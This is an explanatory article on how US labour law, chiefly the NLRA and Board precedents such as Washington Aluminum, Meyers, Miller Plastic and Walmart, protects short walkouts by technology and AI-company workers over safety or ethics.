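# Legal protection for short walkouts by US technology and AI workers over safety or ethics

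## How US labour law protects workers who act together

Since 1935, US federal law has protected private-sector employees who stop work together over pay, hours or working conditions. They do not need a union, and an hour-long walkout can qualify as readily as a month-long strike. Since 2018, technology workers have used short walkouts and other protests to object to their employers' government and military contracts, climate records, handling of sexual harassment and, most recently, development of artificial intelligence. These purposes are further from the law's core. How far the law protects these workers depends on what they ask for, how they stop work, what jobs they hold, and which officials are enforcing the law when they complain.

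### Employment at will and the statute that limits it

Most American employees work at will. Unless a contract or statute provides otherwise, their employer may dismiss them at any time for almost any reason, and they may quit at any time. The Labor Code of California, where many leading AI companies are based, presumes that employment is at will. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal after a probation period. Elsewhere, a worker who thinks a dismissal was unfair has to find a law that forbids the employer's reason for it.

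For a private employee who joins a walkout, the law that matters is a statute, the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA). The Constitution is little help. *The Renaissance of the Right to Strike in the United States* (Szymanski, 2026) describes unions' failed attempts to find a right to strike there. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. Public-employee unions also argued that strike bans amount to involuntary servitude, which the Thirteenth Amendment forbids, but courts answered that workers may resign.

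The National Labor Relations Board (the NLRB, or the Board) is the federal agency that decides cases under the Act, and it publishes the full text as *National Labor Relations Act*. Section 7 gives employees the right to form unions, bargain through them, and engage in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Protection for technology staff depends almost entirely on those last two phrases, because so few of them have a union. Szymanski puts union membership across the whole private sector at only 5.7% of workers in 2024. Section 8(a)(1) makes it an unfair labour practice, the Act's term for conduct it forbids, for an employer to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees who use their Section 7 rights. Firing someone for taking part in a protected walkout is the clearest example, but threats and lesser discipline also count.

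Under section 2(3) of the Act, workers whose work has stopped because of a current labour dispute remain employees until they find a substantially equivalent regular job. Workers who walk out in such a dispute have therefore not resigned, although in some strikes the employer may permanently replace them.

### When one person counts as a group

Workers who walk out together by arrangement are clearly acting in concert. The question is harder when one engineer speaks up in a meeting, or sends the first message proposing a walkout, and loses her job before anyone has joined her.

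The Board's main precedent for such cases involves Kenneth Prill, a truck driver for Meyers Industries. The company fired him after he refused to keep driving a truck and trailer with faulty brakes and asked state inspectors to examine them. The Board ruled against him in 1984, and again in 1986 after an appeals court sent the case back. It held that Prill had acted only for himself, without other drivers' authority, even though they would also have benefited from working brakes. Under this precedent, one employee's refusal to do something dangerous, however reasonable, is not by itself concerted activity.

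The 1986 decision also settled when a lone employee does qualify. According to *Myers Lives* (2025), a case note by the law firm Proskauer, the employee must be trying to start, prompt or prepare group action, or must be bringing a genuine group complaint to management. An engineer who writes to colleagues "should we walk out over the on-call rota?" is trying to prompt group action even if nobody replies. One who tells her manager that she personally will not take another night shift is probably not. In a case like the second, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), the Board in May 2026 upheld a ruling that a GE Appliances employee who resisted mandatory overtime had not engaged in protected concerted activity and that the company could dismiss her.

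Since then the argument has been over how to apply *Meyers*. In *Alstate Maintenance* (2019), a baggage handler at Kennedy airport in New York remarked in front of colleagues that they had received no tip for a similar job the year before. The Board, with a Republican majority, found that this was a personal gripe and listed five circumstances that would suggest group action instead: the employer called a meeting to announce a decision about working terms; the decision affected several of those present; the speaker protested instead of merely asking how it would work; the protest concerned the workforce and not just the speaker; and the meeting was the employees' first chance to discuss the matter.

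A Democratic majority of the NLRB overruled *Alstate* in *Miller Plastic Products* (August 2023) and restored a factual inquiry into all the evidence. The NLRB's *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for Determining Concerted Activity* describes *Alstate*'s list as a "mechanical checklist". The worker in *Miller* had questioned his company's COVID-19 precautions, and its decision to stay open, at a staff meeting in March 2020. He had also urged a colleague with health problems to raise concerns, but no group action followed.

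The two tests may differ less than the dispute over them suggests. The labour-law blog post *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness* (OnLabor) points out that in both *Alstate* and the decision it overruled, the Board claimed to follow *Meyers* and weigh all the circumstances. The judge who first heard *Miller Plastic* applied the *Alstate* list and still found for the worker. The choice of test probably changes the outcome only in borderline cases, such as a remark made in passing or a complaint that others share but have never discussed.

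*Miller Plastic* is the law as of October 2026, and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, endorsed its reading of "concerted" in June 2025. But the Board may overturn it. Crystal Carey (2026) is the Board's General Counsel, the official who decides which cases to prosecute. Her memorandum of 26 August, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, lists the decision among those she intends to ask the Board to revisit. She told regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime. The Board now has the three votes it traditionally needs to overturn a precedent. It usually applies a new rule to pending cases, so if a company fires an organiser today, the Board could judge her conduct by whatever test is in force when her case reaches it.

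### Protected, unprotected, unlawful

Concerted action can fall outside the Act's protection because of its aim (the law does not treat every cause as "mutual aid or protection") or its method. If a stoppage is protected, the employer may not dismiss or discipline anyone for joining it. An unprotected stoppage is usually still legal, but employment at will applies, so the company may fire the workers who take part. Staff who keep working but refuse one project they object to are unprotected, because the Board treats this as a partial strike.

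Unlawful action is a smaller category. Violence and sabotage are crimes whatever the grievance, and Congress has made it a crime for federal government employees, whom the NLRA does not cover, to strike. Section 8(b)(4) is the part of the Act most relevant to protests about customers. It forbids a labour organisation to strike in order to make one company stop doing business with another. In 1982 the Supreme Court applied it to a longshoremen's union whose members had refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union, in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. A union that struck a cloud provider until it dropped a particular corporate customer would risk the same ruling. Breaking this rule is a civil matter that can lead to an injunction or a claim for damages.

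The ban applies only to labour organisations and their agents, so it does not cover a few colleagues acting on their own behalf. But the Act defines a labour organisation broadly, to include any employee committee that exists even partly to deal with the employer about grievances or working conditions. A standing staff committee that presents demands to management could therefore count as one.

### Who falls outside the Act

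Section 2(3) excludes farm workers, domestic workers, independent contractors, supervisors and the staff of employers under the Railway Labor Act, the separate statute for railways and airlines. The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, though the text does not mention them. An AI company's staff includes both covered and excluded workers, and job titles do not settle who is excluded.

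A staff researcher who designs and runs experiments and has nobody reporting to her has Section 7 rights. The Act defines professional employees as people whose work is mainly intellectual, calls for consistent judgment and rests on advanced study, and they have the same Section 7 rights as other employees. If she works at the company through a staffing firm, she is still an employee, at least of that firm, even though the technology industry would call her a contractor. She would lose protection as an independent contractor only if she were truly in business for herself, which the Board decides from the facts of the relationship, above all how much control the company has over the work.

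A team lead who assigns work is much harder to classify. Section 2(11) defines a supervisor as a person with authority over other employees in any one of twelve respects, including hiring, firing, promoting, rewarding, disciplining, assigning and "responsibly" directing them. Authority to effectively recommend such action is enough, but it must involve independent judgment and not be routine or clerical. In *Kentucky River* (2001), a case about nurses at a residential care facility, the Supreme Court placed the burden of proof on whoever claims that a person is a supervisor, which in a dismissal case means the employer. It also widened the exclusion for skilled workers by rejecting the Board's view that professional judgment used in directing less skilled staff could not count as independent judgment.

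The Board responded in *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), which still supplies the working definitions. To "assign" is to put an employee in a place, on a shift or in charge of significant overall duties; an instruction to do one discrete task is not enough. To direct "responsibly", a person must be accountable for how others perform, so that she stands to suffer if they do badly and she does nothing about it. Judgment is independent when detailed instructions from above do not dictate it. The person must also spend a regular and substantial part of her time on such work, and the Board has accepted as little as 10 to 15%. It held that twelve permanent charge nurses at a Michigan hospital, who matched nurses to patients, were supervisors, but that nurses who took the same role in irregular rotation were not.

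A lead who tells a colleague to rerun last night's evaluation has given a discrete instruction. A lead who decides that one engineer will own the evaluation system for the next half-year, because she judges him the best person for it, has come close to assigning in the *Oakwood* sense. If her ratings also fix her colleagues' bonuses, she is probably a supervisor on the separate ground that she has authority to reward them. In *Yeshiva* (1980), however, the Supreme Court noted with approval that the Board treats engineers who act as project captains for teams of professionals as employees, despite their planning responsibility and their power to direct and evaluate the team. That remark predates *Kentucky River* and appeared in a discussion of managers, so it offers a technical lead only limited support.

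The managerial exclusion is the likely obstacle for a head of policy. In *Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not cover employees who formulate management policy and put it into effect. *Yeshiva* then applied this to the professors of a private university, who in practice decided what it taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. A policy head whose drafts normally become the rules for releasing new models fits that description. If she runs a department, she is likely to be a supervisor as well. An analyst on her team who collects evidence and sets out options for others to choose between is probably still covered.

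Under *Yeshiva*, employees count as managers, and so lose protection, if they take or recommend discretionary actions that effectively control company policy. A safety researcher who only reports test results is covered. But if she sits on a panel that makes a recommendation on each release, and executives nearly always follow it, the company can argue that the panel's members are managers. No decision appears to have tested this argument at an AI laboratory, but the ruling's reasoning implies that the staff with the most formal influence over safety have the weakest claim to protection if they walk out over it.

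Supervisors have only narrow protection. A company commits an unfair labour practice if it fires a supervisor for giving evidence to the Board or for refusing to commit an unfair labour practice, such as disciplining her team over a protected walkout. Firing her for joining the walkout is not an unfair labour practice.

### When the employer gives another reason

Companies seldom write "walkout" on a dismissal letter. They cite performance, a breach of data policy or a reorganisation, and the Board then has to decide what moved them. It uses a test from a 1980 decision, *Wright Line*. Mondaq's *Employee Misconduct*, a law firm's summary, sets out what the General Counsel must show on the preponderance of the evidence, that is, as more likely than not:

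1. The employee engaged in union or other protected concerted activity.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. Hostility to that activity was a motivating factor in the dismissal.

If she succeeds, the burden passes to the employer, which can still win by proving that it would have done the same had the employee never engaged in the activity. The employer must show that it would have acted on a legitimate reason, not just that it had one.

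Direct evidence of an employer's motive is rare, so the Board mostly relies on timing, shifting explanations and unequal treatment. In June 2026 the Board found that a Texas dental practice had unlawfully fired an employee for protected concerted activity (NLRB 2026). The Board's Republican chairman inferred hostility only from the employer's changing account of its reasons. The Democratic member thought there was direct evidence of the motive, in which case the Board need not apply *Wright Line*.

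In *Miller Plastic*, the Third Circuit agreed that an employee's conduct was concerted and that it was a motivating factor in his dismissal, but he still did not win the case. The company said it had dismissed him for a poor attitude, for talking and for lack of profit, after managers saw him on his phone. Ambrozaitis and Devlin, in *Third Circuit Affirms NLRB’s Totality of the Evidence Test*, report that he was "highly skilled", that the company had counselled him about distracting colleagues without formally disciplining him, and that it dismissed three more people soon afterwards to cut costs. The court sent the case back because the judge had passed over the evidence on performance and staff cuts, and the Board had not analysed the point at all. Workers who organise a walkout face the same risk if they have a blemished record or if layoffs follow soon afterwards.

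The same test now governs bad behaviour during protected activity. The Board's 2023 rule gave employees some latitude for outbursts, depending on whether they happened on the shop floor, on a picket line or online. On 23 September 2026 the Board restored its 2020 standard in *Lion Elastomers*, a decision that Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026) calls the new majority's first change of precedent. To be protected, a protester who swears at an executive during a walkout must now show that the company would have tolerated the same language on an ordinary day.

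### From a charge to a court order

An employee brings a Section 8(a)(1) claim by filing a charge with one of the Board's regional offices, and she cannot take the claim to court herself. Filing is free and does not require a lawyer. According to CalChamber's *Unfair Labor Practice Charges*, a guide for employers, she must file the charge and serve it on the employer within six months of the event. Section 8(a)(4) forbids the employer from punishing her for filing.

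Regional office agents then gather evidence and take statements, and the Regional Director decides whether the charge has merit. If it does, the office first tries to settle. If that fails, it issues a complaint in the General Counsel's name, and the Board's lawyers argue the case before an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the Board. The Board cannot enforce its own orders, so if an employer does not comply, the Board has to ask a federal court of appeals to enforce the order. Any party that wants to challenge the order can also do so there.

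The process is weakest for the employee when the Regional Director decides whether to pursue her charge. According to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*, she has two weeks to appeal a dismissal to an office in Washington that answers to the General Counsel, and no court can review the outcome. The General Counsel, a presidential appointee, therefore has the final say on whether a novel claim gets a hearing. For protests over products or AI safety, where the law is unsettled, that decision may matter more than how a judge would rule.

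Most charges never reach a judge, and more than half are withdrawn or dismissed. According to the NLRB's *GC Memorandum 24-03*, regional offices in fiscal 2023 found merit in 41% of charges, settled 96% of the cases they might have pursued and issued 743 complaints out of nearly 20,000 charges. Settlement gets people paid sooner but results in few decisions, which is one reason the law on new kinds of protest develops slowly.

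The Board says a decision on the merits usually takes 7 to 14 weeks, but that no longer looks realistic. The Board lacked a quorum for much of 2025, and McNees' *NLRB 2025 Year End Review* gives the median age of pending cases at the end of that fiscal year as 245 days. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Has 17,000 Open Unfair Labor Cases, Operations Chief Says* reports that in 2026 the agency's head of operations told a lawyers' conference that more than 17,000 investigations were open, 10,000 of them over six months old. Carey's August memorandum reports that staff had completed 9,247 of the investigations pending in January and that cases awaiting a regional decision had fallen by more than half. Under a protocol adopted in December 2025, anyone who files a charge must submit a detailed account with evidence within two weeks, and the charge then waits until an agent is available to take it.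 Someone planning a walkout would do well to keep dated notes and messages from the start.

Later stages add years. In the Texas dental case, the judge ruled in July 2024 and the Board in June 2026. The *Miller Plastic* worker spoke up in March 2020, and his case was still unresolved in June 2025, when the appeals court sent it back. Section 10(j) of the Act lets the Board shorten the wait by asking a federal district court to order reinstatement while the case proceeds, but the Board does this sparingly. In a 2024 case about Starbucks, the Supreme Court told district courts to hold the Board to the same demanding test as anyone else who seeks an injunction.

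Employees who win get modest remedies. The Board can order reinstatement and back pay and make the company post a notice promising not to break the law again, but it cannot fine the employer. In *Thryv* (2022) it added compensation for resulting costs such as medical bills and credit card debt, but appeals courts have split over whether it may, and Carey wants that decision reversed too. The Board subtracts whatever the person earned elsewhere in the meantime from back pay, so an AI researcher who finds an equally well-paid job within a month would be owed roughly a month's salary.

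## Washington Aluminum and Walmart: how a walkout keeps or loses protection

An employee can claim those remedies only if the Act protected her walkout. In Washington Aluminum, the leading case for workers without a union, seven machinists left a freezing workshop in 1959 and won at the Supreme Court three years later. A group of Walmart employees lost at the Board in 2019. They had struck over pay, schedules and health coverage, which are as central to the Act as workplace heating, but the Board found that their strikes were a series carried out under one plan.

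### Seven machinists in Baltimore

The Washington Aluminum Company made aluminium products in Baltimore. According to the Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962), its machine shop had no insulation and several outside doors that the staff had to open often. An oil furnace in the next building supplied most of the heat, and two gas heaters supplied a little more. Several of the eight day-shift machinists had complained to the foreman about the cold.

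On 5 January 1959 the temperature in Baltimore ranged from 11 to 22 degrees Fahrenheit (about −12 to −6 Celsius), with high winds, and the furnace had broken down overnight. Just before the 7.30 start, a machinist named Caron went into the foreman's office to warm up and found it as cold as the shop. The foreman, Jarvis, saw the others huddled together outside the office and said that if they had any guts they would go home. Caron repeated this to the men and said he was leaving. They talked it over briefly, and one later testified that they hoped to get "some heat brought into the plant that way". Jarvis persuaded one man to stay. The other seven left within minutes of the starting buzzer.

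The company's president arrived at about 8:20 and immediately said he would fire the workers if they had all left. He discussed it at length with the general foreman and gave the order to fire them at nine o'clock.

The men had no union, had made no demand that morning, and had broken a plant rule against leaving work without the foreman's permission. The Board nevertheless ordered the company to reinstate them with back pay. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, refused to enforce the order, reasoning that the men had walked out without giving the company a chance to avoid the stoppage by granting a demand. The company also relied on section 10(c) of the Act, which bars the Board from reinstating anyone dismissed "for cause", and argued that breaking the plant rule was such cause.

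### Why the wisdom of the walkout did not matter

The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–0, with two justices taking no part. Justice Hugo Black's opinion first addressed the workers' failure to make a demand. He wrote that Section 7 is broad enough to protect concerted action before, after or at the same time as a demand. A stricter reading would hurt unorganised workers most. The machinists had nobody to present their grievances and no procedure for negotiating, so they "had to speak for themselves as best they could". Several had complained individually before, and the company had given those complaints little attention.

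The company also argued that it was already doing everything it could to repair the furnace, so the walkout was pointless. Black answered that this might show that leaving had been "unnecessary and unwise", but that the reasonableness of the men's decision was irrelevant to whether a labour dispute existed. Section 2(9) of the Act defines a labour dispute as any controversy over the terms, tenure or conditions of employment. The definition depends on what the dispute is about, and the heating of a workshop is plainly a working condition. If protection also depended on good judgement, workers would have to guess before walking out whether a court would later agree with them.

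The plant rule failed as a defence because it would have forbidden every stoppage the foreman had not approved, including the most clearly protected ones. An employer may dismiss people for cause, but breaking such a rule during a protected walkout is not cause. The same reasoning applies to a modern attendance policy, or a calendar system that records an afternoon's walkout as unauthorised leave.

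Black added that the men's conduct was reasonable anyway, since their own foreman had said they should go home. This remark gives companies only a weak argument that the case does not cover a truly foolish walkout, because the Court had already rested its answer on the subject of the dispute and cited a 1938 precedent for it. That test also limits the ruling's value to technology staff. The Act protects engineers who walk out over a night-time on-call rota even if they have misread it, but it may not protect engineers who walk out over a weapons contract, however good their reasons, if the contract does not concern their own conditions of employment.

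The Court also said that the Act does not protect concerted action that is unlawful, violent, in breach of contract, or "indefensible", a label it had earlier applied to action that showed needless disloyalty to the employer. Unlike a public attack on an employer's products, a quiet walkout from a workshop does not raise the problem of disloyalty.

The men did not need to make a demand, but their earlier complaints helped them. The Board relied on testimony about those complaints to show what the walkout was about, and the Court described a "running dispute" over heating on cold days. The ruling on the dismissals also settled whether the company had to bargain with a shipbuilding workers' union, as the Board had ordered, because the union's election majority depended on the votes of four of the seven men.

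The basic rule has survived changes of party control at the Board. In July 2026, the Board found that Inland Waters Pollution Control, a Detroit company, had unlawfully fired two employees for union and other protected activity, including picketing in support of a strike (NLRB case summary, 2026). A judge had first ruled on the case in January 2022.

### One stoppage

In *Polytech* (1972), the Board established a presumption that a single joint work stoppage, such as a refusal to work overtime, is a protected strike. The employer can rebut the presumption only with evidence that the stoppage is part of a "plan or pattern of intermittent action" that fits neither a genuine strike nor normal performance of the job.

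A stoppage can be protected even if it lasts less than one shift, as the Board found in *Farley Candy* (1990). In a 1969 case about a bank in Omaha, a federal appeals court held that strikers need not begin at any particular time of day or stay out for any particular period. Strikers generally don't have to give notice, although a union at a hospital or other health care institution must give ten days' notice.

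Pay complicates walkouts by salaried staff. In *Polytech*, the Board described strikers as accepting a loss of pay and the risk of being replaced. Federal wage rules generally prevent an employer from docking a salaried professional for missing part of a day, so a one-hour walkout may cost an engineer nothing. That should not matter for a single walkout, but if she and her colleagues walk out every week, the company can argue that they are collecting the benefits of working while they strike. Offering to take the hours as unpaid leave would weaken that argument.

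Strikers can also lose the Act's protection by leaving without taking "reasonable precautions" to protect the employer's property from foreseeable, aggravated and imminent danger caused by a sudden stoppage, according to the NLRB's *The Right to Strike*. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed a concrete company to pursue a damages claim in state court against a union whose drivers had walked out with wet concrete in their trucks. A cloud engineer halfway through moving a customer's database should finish the step or hand it over before she joins a walkout. She does not have to stay to prevent ordinary inconvenience, because strikes are meant to cause some disruption.

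### Four strikes at Walmart

None of Walmart's American stores had a union. In 2010 some employees formed a group called OUR Walmart, with help from the United Food and Commercial Workers union, to seek higher pay, more predictable schedules and better health cover. After demonstrations in their own time they turned to strikes, and the NLRB's *Walmart Stores, Inc* (2019) counts four sets of them:

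- October 2012: more than 58 employees in the Los Angeles area.
- Black Friday, November 2012: about 100 employees across the country.
- Late May to early June 2013, the "Ride for Respect": between 100 and 130 employees, most of them on strike for five or six days, travelled by bus to the shareholders' meeting in Bentonville, Arkansas.
- Black Friday, November 2013: a nationwide strike by an unspecified number of employees.

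Walmart did not punish anyone for the 2012 strikes, but its managers read known strikers a script warning that the company considered "hit-and-run" stoppages unprotected and would treat future ones as unexcused absences. After the Ride for Respect, Walmart disciplined or dismissed 54 participants under its attendance policy. Labor Notes' *Walmart NLRB Decision Doesn’t Change Intermittent Strike Rules* breaks this down into 14 dismissals and 40 lesser penalties.

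An administrative law judge ruled for the workers in January 2016 and ordered Walmart to reinstate those it had dismissed. In July 2019 the Board reversed him on this point by two votes to one.

The majority, both Republicans, asked whether the strike was part of "a plan to strike, return to work, and strike again" in support of the same goal. The Board usually has to infer such a plan from how often people stopped work and why. Here the union and OUR Walmart had signed a statement for the hearing that they intended to keep planning strikes "in a manner consistent with" the earlier ones. The majority read this as an admission of a strategy and saw no need to inquire further.

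The majority reasoned that a series of strikes should lose protection because it upsets the balance of risk between the two sides. In a conventional strike, employees withhold all their labour until they win or give up, and the employer may hire permanent replacements in the meantime. People who strike on Black Friday and return a day later, intending to strike again, choose when to inflict harm and are back before the company can realistically replace them. The majority added that the company also finds it hard to prevent the next surprise strike by addressing specific demands.

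Lauren McFerran, the Democratic member, dissented. She argued that under earlier cases, strikers did not lose protection just for planning to strike again. They also had to have set out to "harass the company into a state of confusion", a phrase from a 1954 case, or stayed on the job while refusing the employer's schedule. The Walmart strikers had done neither. They lost their wages, risked replacement and left about six months between the major strikes. No store closed, and none lost more than eight people from an average staff of over 300. She also thought the signed statement described future intentions and proved nothing about what the organisers had planned in 2012.

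The majority's treatment of individuals is the harshest part of the decision. At least 29 Ride for Respect participants had never struck before, but the majority held that by joining they had associated themselves with the plan. It also upheld discipline against two employees at a store in Lancaster, Texas, who had struck for a few days in early May. McFerran called their strike a spontaneous protest at a manager's derogatory remarks about OUR Walmart, but the majority pointed out that both men had returned to work planning to join the Ride for Respect a few weeks later.

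Commentators disagree about how much the decision changed. OnLabor's *Making Bad Law Worse* (2019) treats it as an expansion of the rule against intermittent strikes. Labor Notes, a publication for union activists, takes the opposite view in the title of its article and blames the outcome largely on a "damaging admission". McFerran seems to be right about precedent, since the majority cited no case in which the Board had denied protection to so few strikes so far apart. But the majority said that workers may strike again over the same demands if they decide later that circumstances warrant it. Organisers can still rely on that concession if they do not plan a series of strikes or sign a statement that they have planned one.

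### Telling a second strike from a series

The majority and the dissent drew on largely the same earlier cases, which show how much weight the Board gives to timing and cause.

| Case | Stoppages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Briggs & Stratton* (1949) | 27 walkouts to attend union meetings over about 20 weeks | Unprotected |
| *Pacific Telephone* (1954) | "Hit and run" strikes over nine days, at different offices on different days | Unprotected |
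| *Honolulu Rapid Transit* (1954) | Weekend strikes nearly every week for seven weeks | Unprotected |
| *Robertson Industries* (1975) | Two stoppages, one in November and one in February | Protected |
| *United States Service Industries* (1994) | Three strikes over five months in one national campaign | Protected |
| *WestPac Electric* (1996) | Three strikes within two weeks, each with its own cause | Protected |
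| *Swope Ridge* (2007) | Two weekend strikes three weeks apart over the same wage dispute, with more to come | Unprotected |
| *Walmart* (2019) | Four sets of strikes in 13 months, with an admitted strategy | Unprotected |

Suppose engineers announce a written plan to walk out every Friday until the company hires a second on-call team. After *Walmart*, the company could probably discipline everyone who joined, including someone who came only on the third Friday. If they instead walk out once in March over the rota, and again in June because a manager has cut the pay of a colleague who complained, the June walkout has its own cause and should be protected. But as the example of the two men from Lancaster shows, an employee who reacts to a fresh provocation while also preparing for a planned series may lose protection for both.

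Technology workers organise largely through chat and shared documents, which makes a plan easier to prove. A message such as "we'll keep doing this until they give in" could give the Board the direct evidence it usually lacks.

Jennifer Abruzzo, the General Counsel under President Biden, asked the Board to reconsider its rule on intermittent strikes, and the NLRB's guide to the right to strike still mentions such a request. The Board did not act on her request while Democrats had the majority, and the present Republican majority is unlikely to.

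### Refusing one task

Employees can also lose protection by staying at work and slowing down. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), a company switched the men who loaded its timber into railway wagons from piece rates to an hourly wage that paid them much less. The men agreed to load fewer wagons, a number they thought fair for the new pay, and the company dismissed them. The Board upheld the dismissals because the men, who could have accepted the new terms or gone on strike, had instead stayed at work and drawn wages on terms they had set for themselves.

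The same reasoning explains why the Act does not protect staff who refuse a single project. Szymanski cites a 2015 federal appeals court ruling that the Act protects a strike only if it is "complete". Landry (2016) notes in *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices* that commentators and decision-makers sometimes use "partial" and "intermittent" interchangeably, but a single intermittent walkout is presumptively protected if it is not part of a plan, while a partial strike is unprotected from the first day.

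An AI company may fire an engineer who does all her work except for training one model that she believes is unsafe, because she is drawing her full salary while choosing which of her employer's instructions to follow. Her method is the problem, so she would be no better protected if twenty colleagues joined her refusal or if later tests proved her right about the model. If the same twenty stopped all work for an afternoon, their method would not disqualify them from protection, and the dispute would be about whether the Act covers their reason for stopping.

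The Board treats a strike differently from a refusal to do one task because a striker gives up her pay and her certainty of a job, while an employee who stays on the payroll gives up neither. This distinction can seem perverse, since an engineer who withholds one task costs her employer far less than twenty people who withhold all their work, and her protest is aimed more precisely at what troubles her. Her safest course under the Act is to ask for another assignment. Many managers will agree because a reluctant engineer is not much use on a training run, but the Act does not require them to.

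Some union tactics come close to this line. Labor Notes' *The Hows, Whys, and Whats of ULP Strikes* (2022) suggests that a union facing permanent replacements end its walkout and return to work for an "inside campaign" of working to rule, short disruptions, and pressure on customers and investors. If the employer responds with a lockout, the law bars it from hiring permanent replacements. A union with well-drilled members may find that useful. A handful of engineers without a union could probably be fired for a coordinated slowdown under *Elk Lumber*. Occupying the office is also unprotected under a Supreme Court ruling on sit-down strikes.

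### Permanent replacement

A striker who is protected from dismissal may still find her job filled when she wants to return. The rule comes from *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), which Black also cited on the wisdom of a strike. Telegraph operators in San Francisco went on strike in 1935, and the company brought in operators from its other offices. When the strike collapsed, five of the newcomers wanted to stay. The company took back most of the strikers but kept out five men who had been prominent in the union. The Supreme Court held that the company had unlawfully singled them out. But it also said that an employer may fill strikers' places to keep its business going, and need not dismiss the replacements when the strikers want to return. The case did not require the Court to say this, but employers have relied on it ever since.

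The rule applies to economic strikers, meaning people who strike for better pay, hours or conditions. An employer cannot lawfully fire them for striking, but it can give their jobs to other workers.

Being replaced differs in practice from being dismissed, mostly because of *Laidlaw* (1968). The Board held there that replaced strikers remain employees, so when a replacement leaves, the employer must offer the vacancy to strikers who have unconditionally asked to return. Strikers lose this right if they find equivalent work elsewhere, and the employer can refuse if it has a legitimate and substantial business reason. The NLRB's *Right to strike and picket* describes the result as a preferential list on which strikers wait for openings, whereas a dismissed employee has no place on such a list.

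Workers who walk out for an hour or a day run little risk of permanent replacement, because the employer must hire someone permanently before they offer to return. A company can put a temporary worker on a shop till in a morning, but it could not normally recruit a machine-learning researcher that quickly, and a shortage of such researchers strengthens their bargaining position further. The risk grows when employees say they will stay out until the company meets a demand.

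In 2016 the Board narrowed the reasons for which an employer may permanently replace strikers. Truthout's *Permanent Replacements?* called the ruling a game-changer after *Mackay* had survived intact for almost 80 years. The Board's majority has changed since then, so strikers would be unwise to rely on the ruling.

Vogt and Subasinghe, two lawyers who work for international labour organisations, think it unclear how American courts would treat an employer that uses AI to do strikers' work. They describe two episodes from late 2024. *The Guardian*'s management used AI to write headlines while its journalists were on strike in Britain. In New York, the chief executive of Perplexity, an AI company, offered his firm's services to the *New York Times* when its technology staff walked out, though he later said he had meant technical support, not replacing the strikers. The two lawyers argue that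 the International Labour Organization's principles on the right to strike should forbid such replacement, but those principles have little direct force in American courts.

If a US company automated a team's work during a strike, the dispute would likely be about whether the strikers' jobs still exist. *Mackay* protects replacement workers because an employer may promise them that they can stay, and that reason doesn't apply to software. But the Supreme Court said in *Fleetwood Trailer* (1967) that an employer may decline to reinstate strikers whose jobs it has eliminated for genuine business reasons unrelated to labour relations. The company would present the automation as an efficiency measure, and the strikers would have to persuade the Board that it was retaliation.

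### Striking against an unfair labour practice

Employees who strike against their employer's breach of the Act have much stronger protection. The employer may not dismiss or permanently replace them, and when they offer to return, it must give them their jobs back even if it has to let the replacements go. Graziano defines such a strike as a stoppage that unfair labour practices started or prolonged "in whole or in part", so the breach need not be the only cause, and a strike that began over pay can gain this protection if the employer's unlawful response prolongs it.

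This difference is why unions try to frame walkouts in these terms, as in a large dispute in September 2026. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that guards at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce voted for an unfair-labour-practice strike after about five months of talks. The guards work for contractors such as Allied Universal and Securitas, not for the technology companies. *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商*, in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, lists the union's accusations of bad-faith bargaining, surveillance of staff, retaliatory discipline, changes to working conditions without agreement and interference with the right to strike. Each of these, if proved, could be an unfair labour practice.

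Thousands of guards walked out on 18 September. KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) describes their demands as a path to a $30 minimum wage and better benefits, which are economic. A strike can be over both economic demands and the accusations, but the contractors can use the demands to argue that the accusations were just a label for an economic strike. In late August, before the walkout, Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days after Allied Universal warned of a strike, although the union said it had neither authorised nor threatened one.

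This strategy is risky because workers must strike before anyone has ruled on the breach. Szymanski points out that a union often struggles to prove its true motive for striking, and that its members may be out of work while the case lasts. If the Board eventually finds no unfair labour practice, the strikers count as economic strikers from the start, and replacing them was lawful.

Workers without a union can use the same rule. Suppose a manager warns engineers that anyone who discusses a walkout over on-call hours will lose their bonus. The threat is probably an unfair labour practice, and if the engineers walk out because of it, the company cannot permanently replace them. Their claim that the threat caused the walkout will be easier to believe if they put it in writing at the time than if it first appears in a lawyer's letter months later.

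### Abnormally dangerous work

Under a separate provision, section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, which amended the NLRA, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work at the place of employment" are not on strike. The provision matters most to union members whose contract forbids strikes, as most do, because a strike in breach of such a contract is usually unprotected. The NLRB's guide gives the example of a defective ventilation system in a spray-painting shop, which would let employees leave without breaking the contract.

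*Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974) established what evidence workers need to rely on section 502. In 1971, miners in Pennsylvania discovered that the airflow in their pit had dropped sharply, which can allow explosive gas to build up, and that foremen had falsified the records. The company restored the ventilation but later let some of those foremen return. The miners stopped work because of the foremen's return and refused to take the dispute to arbitration. The appeals court thought an honest belief in the danger was enough for section 502 to apply, but the Supreme Court ruled that a union using the section to justify a strike its contract forbids must present "ascertainable, objective evidence" that an abnormally dangerous condition exists.

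That standard is stricter than the one in *Washington Aluminum*, where the machinists did not have to prove that the cold was hazardous or that leaving was sensible. Employees with no union contract rarely need section 502, since they already cannot be fired for an ordinary protected walkout. Section 502 might still protect them from permanent replacement, because *Mackay* lets an employer replace strikers, and people who leave under section 502 are not strikers.

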